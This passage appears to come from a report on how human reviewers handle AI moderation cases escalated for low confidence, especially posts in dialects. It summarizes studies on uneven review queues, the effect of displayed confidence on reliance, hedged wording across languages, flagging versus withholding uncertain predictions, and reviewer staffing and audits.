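Even a reviewer who knows the dialect may do worse because of what else is in the queue. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first compared which cases three methods escalate, including an ordinary confidence threshold. They set each method to send about 10% of cases to a person. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, they retrained the system with fewer and fewer examples of one label. Under the confidence threshold, that label's share of the escalated tweets rose from 47% to 92%.

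They then tested how people handle such a queue. Each of 226 participants sorted 150 escalated images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth" without being told whether they were right. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds, a second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Participants correctly sorted 72% of the smooth galaxies in the balanced queue, but only 62% in the mostly smooth queue. For non-smooth galaxies, accuracy fell from roughly 78% to 65%, judging by the published averages.

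This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss the rare dangerous object. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven queues, the longer such a run had lasted, the more likely participants were to be wrong when they switched. The researchers don't regard this explanation as settled.

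Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced queue and 65% to 66% in the uneven ones. The queue on its own had no significant effect in the statistical model, probably because people did somewhat better on the rarer kind of galaxy. Overall accuracy still fell because nine out of ten images were of the kind they judged worse.

A queue of dialect posts could easily become this uneven. Suppose a moderation system assigns low confidence to harmless posts in a dialect and escalates so many that they make up 90% of the queue. A moderator who has approved twenty posts in a row might start to suspect the next one and remove it. The participants were not trained reviewers, though, and nobody has shown the same effect for text in a dialect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that their queue may be uneven, which takes almost no effort.

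### When reviewers see the system's confidence

Reviewers often see the system's answer, and sometimes its confidence, before they decide. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. They believed the advice came from an AI system, but the researchers had scripted it to be right on exactly half the puzzles.

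Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on eight puzzles where the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It rose by only 2 points on seven puzzles where the advice was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of advice calibrated and the second miscalibrated. In the terms used here, they varied ranking more than calibration, because confidence was always higher for right advice than for wrong advice in one condition and always lower in the other. Real confidence scores fall between these extremes, so improving them would probably raise accuracy by less than the 18-point gap between the conditions. The two conditions also used different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

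Low confidence made people reject good advice. The study's measure of how strongly people rejected correct advice was 5.96 for low-confidence advice and 0.53 for high-confidence advice. This matters for escalation because almost all the answers in a reviewer's queue are low-confidence. In case A, more than half of the escalated dialect answers were right. A reviewer who knows the dialect well can recognise them as right, but one who doesn't may be in the same position as the study's participants, who in an earlier pilot solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. Such a reviewer would often do better to accept the system's answer, but the low-confidence label gives them a reason to reject it.

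High confidence had the opposite effect, and participants more often gave up a right answer for a wrong one. An operator who audits high-confidence answers at random should therefore hide the confidence score from the auditors. Otherwise they may approve the high-confidence dialect errors that the audit is meant to find.

### The same warning in different languages

Words such as "probably" can affect people differently depending on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, along with the beginning of an AI system's response, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer. They never saw the system's answer,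 so only the wording could influence them.

The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, was wrong on exam questions when it used strongly confident wording. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of how often a person would accept a confidently worded error.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People relied on strongly confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
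| GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of accepting a confident error | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The estimate assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which would not be true of a competent reviewer who sees the whole answer. The comparison between languages is more informative. The same Japanese speakers relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to hedging being so common in Japanese that it works less well as a sign of doubt.

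Terranova and colleagues, by contrast, found that Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty phrases than speakers of other languages did. The two studies used different phrases, but a phrase could also sound less certain and still lead people to rely on it more. An operator therefore can't translate a warning such as "the system is not sure about this" and assume it will make reviewers equally careful in every language. Rathi and colleagues tested only languages with plenty of training data, so the effect in dialects is unknown.

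### Withholding an uncertain answer or flagging it

Some systems hide uncertain answers from the person who decides, so that the answers can't influence the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding these answers can put some groups at a disadvantage. Its example is a lender whose staff see a model's prediction for most loan applicants but decide alone when the model is uncertain. If a group is rare in the training data, the model is uncertain about its members more often, so they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer handles their case, even if they are as creditworthy as other applicants.

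The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 prohibits a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think that withholding predictions could fail this test, because less harmful alternatives exist. The Act lists race as a protected characteristic but not language variety, so a claim about a dialect would probably have to show that the rule disadvantages an ethnic group.

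The paper's alternative is "selective friction", in which the decision-maker always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. Everyone goes through the same process, and nobody loses the information in the prediction. The paper argues that this is legally safer but leaves open whether it leads to better decisions. It cites research by Angelova and colleagues in which most human overrides of a model were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. The paper's cases, on credit and predicting reoffending, are hypothetical.

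Flagging solves less of the problem for an escalation rule than for the lender. The lender's staff decide every application anyway, but under an escalation rule, dialect speakers have to wait when their requests go to review, whether or not the reviewer sees the system's answer. And if reviewers react to the flag as Fregosi's participants reacted to low confidence, they will reject many correct answers.

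An operator could combine the two designs by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's, as the participants in the puzzle experiment did. This takes more time per case, but it keeps the system's answer from influencing the reviewer's first judgement and still lets the reviewer use that answer afterwards. It also produces a record of how accurate reviewers are without help.

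### Checking the reviewers in each variety

Elswah recommends that moderators decide only on content in their own dialect. To do this, an operator has to allocate reviewers' time by the number of escalations in each variety, not the number of requests. In case A, the two varieties have equal numbers of requests, but 400 of the 550 escalated answers are in the dialect. If half of the reviewers know the dialect, they can handle 275 of these, and the other 125 go to reviewers who don't. If reviewers who know the dialect correct 90% of errors and the others correct 60%, about 37 escalated errors would remain, compared with 19 if reviewers who know the dialect handled all 400 answers.

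The operator can measure reviewers' accuracy by adding pre-labelled answers to the queue without marking them as tests. Speakers of the dialect have to do the labelling. Some of the test answers should be correct, to show how often reviewers make a correct answer wrong. About 30 known errors in each variety would usually be enough to distinguish a correction rate of 90% in one from 60% in the other, but not to detect a gap of 10 points.

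Without this check, weak reviewing can make the escalation rule look wasteful. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the escalated errors in case A, they will record 114 errors in 400 reviews, an apparent review yield of 28.5% when the true yield is 47.5%. An operator who trusts that figure might conclude that the rule sends too many dialect answers to review and lower the threshold, which would let more errors through. An audit by the same reviewers would also understate the residual error rate, so that 10% would look like 6%.

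The comparison should also include delay. The average extra wait per request is the share of requests escalated multiplied by the time a review takes. If every review takes four hours, the average extra wait in case A is 1.6 hours for dialect requests and 0.6 hours for standard ones. If the few reviewers who know the dialect have a backlog and need twelve hours, the average for dialect requests rises to 4.8 hours, eight times that for standard ones.

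Matching requests to reviewers who know the dialect can therefore mean a longer wait, especially when demand jumps. BSR reports that Meta's case volume rose to as much as ten times its normal level on peak days in May 2021, and that staff said there were too few Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to cope. An operator can set a maximum wait, after which a request goes to reviewers who know a related variety. The operator should measure these reviewers' accuracy on the dialect beforehand. If they are right less often than the system is on the escalated answers, sending them the request adds delay and errors.
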